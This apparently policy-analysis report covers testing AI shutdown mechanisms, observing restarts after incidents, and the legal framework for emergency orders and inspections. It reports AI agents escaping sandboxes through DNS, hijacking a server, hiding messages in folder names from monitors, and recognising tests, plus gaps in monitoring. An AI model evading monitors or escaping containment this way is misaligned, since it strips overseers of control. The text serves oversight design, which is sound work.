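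Two weeks before the drill, Larkfield's engineers list everything that depends on Heron. Some dependencies are easy to miss. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty change to a group of computers that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some public services. Errors in ChatGPT's search function rose sharply for about 35 minutes. If Larkfield's coding tool needs Heron, the engineers check that it can switch to Kestrel. They also agree in advance on what would make them abandon the drill, such as a failed payment system. The auditor should report an abandoned drill as a result too.

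Larkfield knows the week of the drill but not the hour. The inspector picks 2:40 on a Thursday morning and gives the order to whoever is on call. Night is a better time to look for weaknesses than mid-morning, when the system is at its best. OpenAI, for example, said that as of late October only alerts from frontier training could wake someone at any hour. Alerts about most other work waited for business hours because there were too many false alarms to page people all night.

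From then on the auditor records when the duty manager understood the order, when they entered it, when the first copy stopped and when the last one did. These times should come from a clock that Larkfield doesn't control, since the clocks on its own machines may differ by several seconds. The auditor should also let the staff make mistakes. If the manager can't find the right password, the time spent looking for it is part of the measurement. A model may behave differently in a drill than in a real emergency. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognize tests.

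The auditor then confirms from independent signals that nothing is still running, which is the most important step. Larkfield's control panel will show Heron as stopped, but the panel is part of the system under test. So the auditor sends Heron requests from outside, looks for network traffic from its machines, and compares the cloud provider's usage data with the panel. The auditor can also check electricity use. If Heron runs on 2,000 chips that each draw 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle, stopping it should cut the load by 1.2 megawatts. A forgotten copy on 16 chips would add less than 10 kilowatts, too little to notice on a large building's meter. To find small copies, the auditor needs a list of every program that has loaded model weights, with the hashes of those weights.

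The auditor can test that search as well. Before the drill, a trusted engineer starts ten decoys, which are small, harmless models not on Larkfield's official list. If the search finds only seven, it would probably miss real copies too. Finding all ten is encouraging but not conclusive, because a search that misses a quarter of copies would still find all ten decoys about 6% of the time.

Larkfield should record every failure, including those that somebody fixed on the spot. If the stop took seven minutes and not five, the report should give the seven minutes and the reason. After the repair, the auditor repeats the whole test at a similar hour, because a fix to one part often breaks another. (Putting Heron back into service is a restart and needs its own clearance.)

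### From the first alert to the last output

The drill above starts with an order, but in a real emergency most of the time passes before anyone gives one. Before the shutdown begins, monitoring has to detect the problem, somebody has to verify that the alert is real, and somebody has to decide to stop.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives times for the earlier stages. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff then had a further 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Goryachev reports that OpenAI described the same 30-minute window in its September 2 letter to members of Congress.

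OpenAI said that by late October the alerts were faster, usually reaching staff within 15 minutes. The 30 minutes for verification still applied. The company was working on a safeguard that would automatically pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert in that time.

| Stage | OpenAI's published time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, up to the alert | Usually within 15 minutes | 33% |
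| Verification and decision | Up to 30 minutes | 66% |
| Execution | Up to 35 seconds | 1.3% |

Even when the total time is measured from the alert, execution takes up only 1.9% of it. Eliminating those 35 seconds would therefore hardly matter, whereas halving verification time would save 15 minutes. Suppose 1,200 agents, the number METR counted on the July message board, each take one action every ten seconds. They would take 4,200 actions in 35 seconds and 216,000 in half an hour.

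Real responses can miss these limits and targets. In the September incident, staff took two and a half hours to stop the run by hand, although a person had begun reviewing the alert within minutes. NDTV reported OpenAI as saying that the failure of the automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". If the alert was of the most severe grade, staff took about two hours longer than the limit the company had published a month earlier. Control Room should make the last step in stopping a run more reliable, but staff could still disagree about whether to take it.

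Diario TI reports that the monitor can now send a stop order to Control Room by itself when an alert is serious enough, which removes the 30-minute delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI's goal is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. When stops are automatic, every false alarm interrupts somebody's work, so engineers will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. An auditor should ask for the number of false alarms and for every change to the alert threshold. OpenAI declined to give Congress the logs of the July incident, so lawmakers cannot check how long each step took.

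Detection is also the stage that can fail completely. Axios describes Anthropic's tests of the monitoring for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 40 simulated attacks and ten trials. The monitors missed half of the attacks in every trial and reliably caught only eight. Even a fast shutdown switch is useless against an attack that triggers no alert. A test of the whole chain should therefore begin with a staged incident that the monitoring team doesn't know about, rather than with a shutdown order.

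### How many clean tests are enough

The formula for sampling clearance records also works for drills, with p as the chance that the shutdown mechanism fails and n as the number of clean, independent trials. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With four clean drills, p, the upper limit on the failure rate, is 53%. A mechanism that fails slightly more often than it works would still have about a 5% chance of passing all four. A year of clean monthly drills would lower the limit to 22%, and a year of clean weekly drills would lower it to about 6%. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, Larkfield needs 299 clean trials, the same number as for defective records. At four drills a year, that would take about 75 years. A single failure raises the requirement to 473 trials.

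No company will ever prove by full drills alone that its shutdown mechanism is reliable, and regulators shouldn't write a rule that assumes one can. Full drills are for finding faults. A single drill that reveals a forgotten checkpoint or a wrong telephone number was worth running, however wide the confidence interval on the mechanism's reliability.

Larkfield could run 299 component tests in an afternoon by starting and stopping small jobs, but the tests wouldn't be independent. They would use the same software version, staff and network, so one hidden fault could affect all of them or none. Spreading the tests over several months, data centers, job types and hours of the day makes the number more meaningful. Even then, 299 clean tests support a claim only about that component, and not about other parts of a shutdown, such as whether the duty manager would answer the telephone.

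### Proof tests and changing software

Refineries and chemical plants have tested their shutdown mechanisms for decades. Feldgoise and colleagues mention the plants' safety instrumented systems, which halt a process when conditions become dangerous. A shutdown valve may stay open for years, and if it rusts in place, nobody notices until it has to close. Engineers therefore test it at regular intervals, a practice called proof testing.

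Let λ be the rate at which hidden faults appear and T the time between tests. Right after a successful test, the chance that the valve is broken is practically zero. After a time t it is about λt, as long as that number is small, and just before the next test it reaches λT. The average over the interval is half of that:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

If hidden faults appear at a rate of 0.1 a year, a yearly test gives a failure probability of 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05, so the valve would fail in one emergency out of 20. A quarterly test gives 0.1 × 0.25/2 = 0.0125, or one in 80. The industrial standard IEC 61508 has four grades of reliability, and both values fall into the lowest, which runs from one failure in ten to one in 100.

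The formula is useful for AI mainly as an argument for frequent testing, because its assumptions don't hold for software. Metal rusts at a fairly steady rate, but a program that worked yesterday will work today unless something around it changes, and at an AI developer something is always changing. Suppose Larkfield's engineers make 50 changes a week to the software that runs its models, and one change in 10,000 accidentally disables the stop. That comes to 0.26 faults a year, so with yearly tests the stop would fail about one time in eight. The one-in-10,000 rate is a guess, and no AI developer is known to have published the real number. Larkfield should run an automatic stop test after every such change, before the change goes live, instead of testing on a fixed schedule.

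The formula also assumes that a test finds every fault and that faults are independent of emergencies. The second assumption suits a valve, which rusts whether or not the tank is overheating. But an intruder who has taken over a group of computers may also be able to disable the shutdown mechanism, so it is most likely to fail when the company needs it. An auditor should therefore run some drills without the normal controls, to see whether Larkfield can still cut off the network or the power.

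### Blowout preventers and trading systems

Regulators in other industries already supervise emergency shutoff devices. A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of an oil well that can seal it if oil and gas surge up the pipe. In American waters, companies generally have to pressure-test theirs every 14 days. They must notify the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement at least 72 hours before the initial test so that its officials can watch. If no official comes, the company must send in the results within 72 hours. An AI regulator could adopt this rule almost unchanged. Its officials would have the right to attend tests, but a small agency wouldn't have to attend every one.

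The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which killed 11 workers, shows that a shutdown mechanism can pass its tests and still fail in an emergency. The rig's blowout preventer had passed its pressure tests. Forensic engineers who examined it for the government concluded that the blades meant to cut the drill pipe could not close because the pipe had buckled and lay partly outside their path. A pressure test shows that closed valves hold, but not that they can close on a bent pipe. The AI equivalent is a stop test on an idle job with no problems. A better test would use a job under full load with many agents at work.

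Financial regulators focus on speed and on knowing what to stop. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, much as OpenAI gives each research job an identifier. Its compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach somebody who does. The firm assesses its own systems once a year. Regulators can ask for the results but don't normally watch a test, so verification is weaker than in the offshore regime.

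On August 1, 2012, the American firm Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading system. In that time it made more than four million trades and lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. A technician had copied new trading software to only seven of eight servers. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that pointed to an error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. When the market opened, the eighth server ran an old function and sent out a flood of unintended orders. Staff then removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made things worse.

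Knight's computers could have stopped within seconds if somebody had known what to switch off. The alert existed, but staff took three-quarters of an hour to verify the problem and decide what to do. A switch that cancels unexecuted orders also can't reverse a completed trade, just as stopping an AI agent can't recall the emails it has sent. For both reasons, an auditor should care more about how long Larkfield's staff take to order a shutdown than about the seconds the system then takes to stop.

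### The cost of drills

Companies will object that drills cause the outages they are meant to prevent, and they have evidence. On December 11, 2024, OpenAI made a routine change, introducing a new telemetry service to improve reliability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* reports that the service overwhelmed the software that manages the company's large groups of computers, leaving ChatGPT and other services impaired or unavailable from 3:16 to 7:38 p.m. A careless shutdown drill could easily do the same. The Indian Express also warns that stopping AI abruptly could disrupt power grids and financial systems that depend on it, and that hackers could take over and use a kill switch.

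A drill on Heron, which only Larkfield's engineers use, would lose them some work. Kestrel has paying customers, so its drills need more care. Larkfield's models brought in $900 million last year, so stopping all of them for an hour would cost about $100,000 in revenue, plus whatever customers lose. That is affordable once a year at a quiet hour, after a partial drill has succeeded and customers have had notice.

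Some customers may be unable to manage without Kestrel for an hour. A hospital that relies on it should be exempt from the full drill, but Larkfield should then test the hospital's backup with the hospital's consent. If no backup exists, the regulator needs to know that before it issues an emergency order, because the order would cut off the hospital without warning.

The danger that hackers could trigger a shutdown is harder to dismiss. Larkfield could require two people to approve a shutdown of Kestrel, which would protect against one stolen password but add minutes of delay in an emergency. If the mechanism fails closed, an attacker who disables the control system also stops every model behind it. Failing closed is still the right choice for research, where a halt mostly causes delay. For a public service that hospitals use, switching to an earlier model would be safer than shutting down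 completely, and an auditor should test that the switch works.

A reasonable annual testing schedule for Larkfield would include an automatic stop test after every relevant software change, a partial drill of Heron each month, and one full drill each for Heron and Kestrel. At least one full drill should take place at night, and at least one of the year's drills should begin with a staged incident instead of an order.

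## Watching a restart as it happens

Larkfield restarts Heron after drills, when the model was working normally an hour earlier, and after incidents, when it has already done something wrong. After an incident, Larkfield relies on its own explanation of what happened and its own repair. An inspector who reads the file a month later may find that the explanation was mistaken, but the model will have been running since the restart.

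### Why restarts go wrong

Staff can misunderstand the cause. When OpenAI rebuilt its hijacked server in July, it also happened to clear the agents' message board, which removed the most visible sign of the real problem just before the restart. By July 8 the agents had a new board that hid messages in folder names.

The repaired system may also differ from the one that reviewers approved. A repair can change the standing instructions, tools or monitoring as well as the weights, and these changes can strongly affect how the model behaves. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service. So the approval may provide little assurance if somebody restarts the same weights with different settings.

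Commercial pressure to restart grows with every day of a halt. In late September 2026, OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models and had just cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* observed that this left Anthropic in a strong position with its new model, Opus 5.5. OpenAI resumed training three days after news of the cancellation. There is no evidence that competition hurried the decision to resume, and the cancellation suggests that OpenAI could resist some pressure, but nobody outside the company could tell how much competition had mattered.

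### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI announced the first of its training pauses on August 18. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had stopped its frontier models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided job by job what else could resume. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks.

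Before work resumed, jobs that ran untrusted code had to move into stronger sandboxes. OpenAI also added network controls meant to stop a single hacked job from reaching the internet by itself. It began to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about a fifth as much inference computing as the work it covered.

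OpenAI restarted work in a sensible order. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to the new environments, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller ones tested the safeguards. On August 7, while many jobs were still waiting, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities and extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, which would have made a clearance for Astra signed the day before out of date.

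The August post described the two-week pause in the past tense and gave no dates for it. Even a regulator with a right to attend the restart would have needed to know its date in advance.

The September pause began with a much smaller breach. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in training had to identify the person behind a blog post using only an offline copy of the web. The agent found that the DNS service, which looks up internet addresses, could reach the live internet, and used it to question a public chatbot. After the chatbot confirmed that Paris is the capital of France, the agent sent it 18 more questions.

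OpenAI abandoned that model for good, although its training had already penalized the behavior correctly. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking the system further to look for other gaps. It added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the breach.

OpenAI also set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, which still had a few outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in almost every one of these services, the agents found weaknesses that gave them limited internet access. If OpenAI had resumed as soon as it closed the DNS gap, much as it did after repairing the server in July, it would have restarted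 with all those weaknesses in place. A restart test should therefore cover much more than the fault that caused the halt.

OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network and decided to train its frontier models without internet access. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the restart on October 23, 22 days after it happened. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports the company's main assurance, that the tests had found no way to get online that was both trivially easy and hidden from its monitors. This wording allows for a difficult route that the monitors would miss, or an easy one that they would catch. Detection may not be enough, since the September run continued for about two and a half hours after a person had acknowledged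 the alert.

Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself judged these protections sufficient. The research network also keeps the connections it needs to operate, so it isn't physically cut off. But Exame reports that researchers gave the attacking agents code and hints, which makes the test harder for the protections to pass than if the agents had started from nothing.

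Outsiders could confirm at least one finding. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agents discovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and that its maintainers have since released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. This proves that the flaw was real, but not how many others the agents missed.

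METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had tested OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published on October 22, three weeks after the restart.

According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the four outside groups OpenAI signed in November are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and Goodfire's main task includes monitoring training runs. If OpenAI has to halt again in that time, these people could be very useful observers. But no known term of their agreements entitles them to hear about a restart in advance or to stop one.

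### How a government halt would end

American officials have already restricted AI models without a law written to govern how such restrictions begin or end. *Thinking Outside the Box*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that the Commerce Department used its export powers in June to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The White House also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to vetted partners for 12 days after its launch.

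The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has the most detailed rules for ending a halt. Every emergency order would state the criteria for rescinding it and, if a repair could remove the danger, describe the repair. The Secretary of Commerce would have to rescind the order once the developer met the criteria. A developer could apply for rescission at any time and would get a written answer within 14 days. After refusing, the Secretary could summarily reject another application based on nothing new.

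The Secretary could also rescind part of an order, or write the order so that it applies only when certain safeguards are missing. Commerce could therefore allow a restart in stages, for instance by letting 20 engineers use a model under full monitoring before anyone else does.

But an order can also expire. The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose Commerce suspends Kestrel, and Larkfield waits until the last permitted day to request a hearing.

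| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce serves the provisional order on Larkfield |
| 10 | Larkfield requests an expedited hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary's deadline for deciding the hearing |
| 40 to 44 | The Secretary can issue a final order, after making a full written finding |
| 45 | Without a final order, the provisional order lapses |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

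A provisional order lapses at its 45-day limit or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. Here, seven days after the decision would be day 47, so the 45-day limit applies. If the decision came on day 30, the order would lapse on day 37.

The Secretary can't issue a final order while a requested hearing is undecided, or after the provisional order has lapsed. If the decision missed its deadline and came on day 46, the provisional order would already have lapsed. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order without materially different facts, so a late decision could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

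A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. This protects the company from renewals made out of habit.

When an order lapses, the developer can restart the model the same day, without anyone having to inspect the repair or confirm that one was made. The Secretary would have to notify committees of Congress within seven days. The duty to publish covers only final orders, renewals and rescissions, so the public might never hear of a provisional order that lapsed.

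Rescission also leaves a gap, because the Secretary must rescind an order if the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer has not met the criteria. Commerce could make an inspector's presence at the restart one of those criteria, but Larkfield could refuse to admit the inspector and argue that the risk was gone. The sponsors could close both gaps by requiring notice and an observer for the first restart after any emergency order, however the order ended.

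The Kill Switch Act sets no time limit for an order and no criteria or procedure for lifting it. A company could appeal at the start, but the bill does not cover what happens after a successful repair. A model could stay off for months because no official wanted to sign the release, or the Secretary could lift the order with one telephone call after complaints from large customers. The company would at least have to preserve the weights and telemetry, which any diagnosis would need.

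UA.News reports that California's officials would lift an order once the imminent danger has passed and investigate afterwards. But a model that is switched off poses little imminent danger, so on a literal reading the order could end as soon as the model was shut down. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because its test is whether the risk would exist if the Secretary lifted the order. California's legislators should adopt that test.

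### A restart in eight steps

No known AI law prescribes how to restart a model. The procedure below is inferred from OpenAI's experience and from practice in nuclear power and aviation. Each step ends in a hold point, where the restart pauses until a named person agrees to continue. Suppose Larkfield has halted Heron because it escaped its sandbox in about one in 2,000 sessions.

| Hold point | What an observer sees in the room | What read-only telemetry shows | What stops the restart |
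|---|---|---|---|
| Cause established | Engineers reproduce the escape on an isolated copy | Original logs of the incident | They cannot reproduce it, or some events remain unexplained |
| Fix tested | Staff try the old escape and new variants on the repaired system | Blocked connections and alerts | Any variant works |
| Version matched | An engineer computes the hashes of the weights, settings and monitoring software | The hash of each copy as it loads | A difference from the cleared version that nobody recorded |
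| Shutdown retested | The duty manager stops a job under full load | The time of the last output | The stop takes longer than five minutes, or a copy survives |
| Limited start | Twenty engineers begin ordinary work | Every running job and whether its monitor is on | An unlisted job or an inactive monitor |
| Observation period | On-call staff review each alert | Numbers of sessions and alerts, and response times | An escape, or a severe alert that nobody resolves in 30 minutes |
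| Expansion | Managers decide to admit 100 users, then all 400 | The same figures for each group | Alerts grow faster than use |
| Sign-off | The approver reads the file and answers objections | The final list of versions and open alerts | An objection without an answer |

For the first hold point, the observer should ask for an explanation that covers everything staff saw, not only the fault they repaired. A good question in early July would have been "What were the agents doing on that server?", which the leaders handling the outage could not have answered. Staff should also copy the damaged system before they repair it, so that a rebuild doesn't erase the evidence.

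Sometimes nobody can find the cause of an escape, because a model's behavior varies and the escape may not happen again. Larkfield could then abandon that version of Heron, as OpenAI did with its model in September. If it restarts Heron anyway, the record should list the cause as unknown, and the observation period should be longer.

OpenAI's test of its new monitoring is a useful model for the second hold point. The company replayed the recorded activity from July with the new safeguards in place, and they raised the alarm well before the break-in, Business Today reports. Any fix ought to pass such a replay. But OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitor better at recognizing this kind of behavior, so the result is weaker evidence about the next incident. A replay also doesn't show how agents would respond to the safeguards. Live agents that find one route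 blocked will look for another, so the observer should bring a few variants that Larkfield's engineers haven't seen.

Brotli shows why the version needs its own check. Its developers fixed the root cause of the flaw in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. Anyone who checked only the source code would have thought the flaw was gone, while many companies were still running the flawed version. At Larkfield, the observer should compare hashes on the machines that will run Heron, because an engineer may have repaired a file that those machines don't use.

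### A live feed for the regulator

An inspector can't sit beside every engineer during a limited start, so inspectors have to observe much of it through telemetry. OpenAI's Control Room could supply some of this telemetry because, as Raj explains, every research job has to register there before it can use a model. A regulator with a read-only copy of the register, which no regulator is known to have, could see each job return after a halt.

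America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has received live data from power plants since the 1990s. Its Emergency Response Data System collects a limited set of readings from a plant's computers, including the condition of the reactor core, any release of radioactivity and the weather. New readings arrive every 15 to 60 seconds. NRC staff can use the system to follow an accident, but not to operate the plant.

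The plant's operator must switch the link on within an hour of declaring an alert or a more serious emergency. That would be too late for an AI restart. When OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet on July 8, the company declared no new emergency because the people in charge did not know about it. An AI feed should therefore start before the first job.

The feed could be as narrow as the nuclear one. Counts of running copies, hashes, blocked connections, alerts and response times would be enough, and would not reveal what engineers asked the model. The feed should also list unmonitored jobs, such as the evaluations that led to the July break-in, because they produce no alerts.

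### How long to observe

The length of the observation period depends on how often the problem used to occur. If Heron still escaped in one session in 2,000, Larkfield would need about 6,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it happen:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^6,000 ≈ 0.95

Twenty engineers who each start 15 sessions a day produce 300 sessions a day, so they would need 20 days to reach 6,000. If the monitor caught only half of the escapes, they would need 40 days. All 400 engineers could produce 6,000 sessions in one day, but if the repair had failed, the whole company would be exposed to the fault at once.

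Twenty clean days would suggest that the repair had some effect. To show with the same confidence that it had cut the rate below one in 20,000, Larkfield would need about 60,000 clean sessions, which would take the small group 200 days. Most of those sessions have to come from the expansion, so the monitoring and the feed should continue until the final sign-off.

The sessions also have to be long enough. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* quotes OpenAI as saying that its earlier models "would simply stop and return to the user" when they reached the limits of a sandbox. OpenAI's new long-running model often kept trying, and in one case spent an hour finding a way out. An observer would learn little about a model like that from ten-minute sessions, even after watching a thousand of them.

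For some faults, a much shorter period would be enough. In July, the agents were back on the internet soon after the evaluations resumed, and the break-in at Hugging Face began about three days later. Two days of observation with the monitors on would probably have caught the agents.

### Davis-Besse and the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin steel lining still held back the pressure. The NRC had wanted the plant to check for leaks by the end of 2001, but let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that it had done so in large part to spare the company expense.

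The NRC was stricter about the restart. It applied Inspection Manual Chapter 0350, its procedure for plants shut down because of serious problems. A panel of NRC officials drew up a restart checklist, held regular public meetings near the plant and had inspectors verify the items. The company quickly bought a replacement lid from an unfinished plant in Michigan. It also had to repair other safety equipment and show that its staff would report problems, which took longer.

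In the fall of 2003, the company brought the plant to its normal pressure and temperature without starting the nuclear reaction, and looked for leaks for a week. It then told the NRC that it was ready to restart. In December, an NRC team watched the operators at work and found weaknesses in how they ran the plant, which delayed the restart. The NRC approved the restart on March 8, 2004, and its inspectors watched around the clock as the reactor started up. The NRC also ordered outside assessments every year for five years.

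The December inspection is the best argument here for watching a restart live. The lid was new and the equipment had passed its tests, but the officials learned something about the operators that they would have struggled to learn from documents. But an AI regulator can't copy the two-year timetable, because an AI developer would have replaced the halted model several times in that period, while a reactor stays much the same.

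Aviation regulators faced a restart involving hundreds of copies of the same plane, the Boeing 737 MAX. After one crashed in October 2018, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the others keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on the plane's software. A second MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346, and regulators around the world grounded the plane.

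Boeing kept predicting an early return. In December 2019, the FAA's administrator told the company's chief executive that its schedule was unrealistic and that some of its public statements seemed intended to hurry the agency. FAA pilots tested the repaired plane in the summer of 2020, and regulators from Canada, Brazil and Europe helped review the new pilot training. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months.

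Even then, an airline had to install the new software, change some wiring and make a test flight with each aircraft before returning it to service. For newly built planes, the FAA issued the airworthiness certificates itself instead of delegating this to Boeing. An AI regulator likewise needs to approve a repair and then check separately that every copy of the model has it. That check takes far less work for models than for airliners, because the regulator can compare hashes.

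The MAX's later history shows the limits of such a review. In April 2021, airlines took dozens of MAX jets out of service again because a production change had caused an electrical fault. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight because Boeing's workers had left out the bolts that held it. Neither fault was related to the earlier crashes, and a review of the software that caused those crashes could not have found the missing bolts.

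### Watching, holding and approving

Lawmakers could limit an observer to watching a restart, let the observer pause it, or forbid the restart until the regulator approves it.

Engineers have long used the mildest version, called a witness point. The company has to say when it will do the work, but it may go ahead if no inspector comes. This causes almost no delay beyond the notice, and an observer who doesn't understand something can record it and ask a specialist later. The company also remains fully responsible, although if the restart goes wrong, people will ask why the inspector in the room said nothing. The drawback is that an official with doubts on July 7 could only have written them down while the evaluations resumed.

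If the official had had the right to call a hold, they could have stopped the restart until somebody explained what the agents had been doing. Holds have to be short because they can be expensive. If a training run uses 20,000 chips that rent for $3 an hour each, a one-day hold wastes $1.44 million. A reasonable rule would let the observer stop a restart for 24 hours on grounds agreed in advance, such as those in the last column of the protocol, and require a senior official to justify any extension in writing.

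Holding a restart takes more expertise than watching one, but the observer only has to notice that an agreed condition isn't met. Inspectors may still hesitate to use this power against engineers who know more than they do. The regulator should publish how often inspectors use it, because a year without holds could mean either that restarts were done very well or that inspectors were reluctant to intervene.

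Requiring approval gives the public the most protection against a company that is in a hurry, but it is also the most burdensome option. The model stays off until officials understand the repair, so the regulator needs specialists who can judge it and are available that week. A deadline helps, but the law must then specify what happens if officials miss it. If the restart may go ahead anyway, the developer benefits from every delay at the agency.

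A regulator that approves a restart also shares responsibility for the outcome. After the MAX crashes, investigators for a House committee blamed the FAA's oversight as well as Boeing. Officials who have approved a restart may be slow to order another halt, because doing so would mean admitting a mistake. Or they may protect themselves by refusing every restart about which there is any doubt, and there will always be some doubt about a frontier model.

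A regulator should probably have the right to watch every restart that follows a reportable incident, and to call short holds. The developer should need the regulator's approval only after an emergency order or if its previous restart failed. Under these rules, if the hijacking of OpenAI's server had been reportable, a regulator would have watched the July 7 restart. OpenAI would also have needed approval for the October 1 restart, because the agents had escaped again after the July one.

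An approval should list what the officials examined and what they did not. On October 1, for example, they might have approved the network controls after seeing the attack results, while recording that nobody had tested the controls against a more capable model. OpenAI admits that future models may find other ways out.

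## Legal limits, secrecy and the protection of witnesses

Larkfield might refuse to admit an inspector who comes to watch it restart Heron, and in the United States it would often have the right to do so. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and three Supreme Court cases largely determine when officials need a warrant to inspect a business.

### Warrants for inspections

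In 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector asked to look around a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho. The agency had selected the firm without receiving a complaint about it. The owner, Bill Barlow, wouldn't let the inspector into the working area without a warrant. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Supreme Court sided with Barlow, although Congress had authorized such visits.

The warrant the Court required is easy to get. The agency needs no evidence that the firm broke a rule if it can show a judge that it chose the firm under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the firm, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

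New York v. Burger (1987) concerned a Brooklyn junkyard where police had found stolen vehicles during a warrantless inspection. The Supreme Court upheld the search because owners in a closely regulated industry can expect less privacy. It held that such inspections are allowed only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspecting without a warrant is necessary, and the law limits inspectors' discretion about as well as a warrant would.

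The Court narrowed this exception in Los Angeles v. Patel (2015). A city ordinance let police read hotels' guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck it down 5–4 because owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The majority held that hotels were not closely regulated, although they needed licenses and had to follow sanitary rules. It noted that the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

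AI development might become the fifth such industry, but probably not soon. The majority in Patel stressed that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to the public, which is harder for a company to argue if its agents break into other companies. But the exception also depends on how thoroughly the government already regulates an industry, and current American AI law mostly requires published documents and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act would add registration and regular audits, so a court might decide differently after those had been in place for a few years. Until then, a regulator should assume that it needs a warrant or the company's consent.

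This need not rule out unannounced visits. For Larkfield's one surprise visit a year, the regulator could draw the date at random under a published plan and get the warrant in advance. Officials can also enter without a warrant in an emergency. That exception may not cover the Kill Switch Act's mandatory inspection, since the company will already have confirmed that it obeyed and could argue that the emergency is over.

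Patel matters more for records. If Larkfield refused to show its auditor a file, it could face fines of up to $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act. A court would rule before Larkfield paid anything, but the fines could grow until it ruled. A hearing within two or three days would make the system fairer and easier to defend. The Court in Patel accepted that police could guard a register until the hearing if they suspected tampering, and an AI regulator could likewise have the company freeze its logs. For a live feed, the company could challenge the rule once, before the feed starts.

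Lawmakers can't avoid these limits just by sending private auditors. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches because federal rules required them. A court could treat a mandatory IVO visit the same way.

Employees may refuse to answer an auditor's questions if the answers could incriminate them, a right that companies don't have. A company can ask its lawyers to investigate an incident and then withhold their interview notes as privileged. The privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so an auditor should request the original logs and question the engineers directly.

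### Trade secrets as property

A company may accept that officials can read its secrets but object to having them published. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose its safety data and use the data to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it takes them.

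The result depended on the protection the law gave when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law let companies mark data as secret, and disclosing those data could amount to a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after 1978, because by then it knew the agency might disclose them. An AI law should therefore specify from the start which findings the regulator will publish, because a vague promise of confidentiality could cost the government money later.

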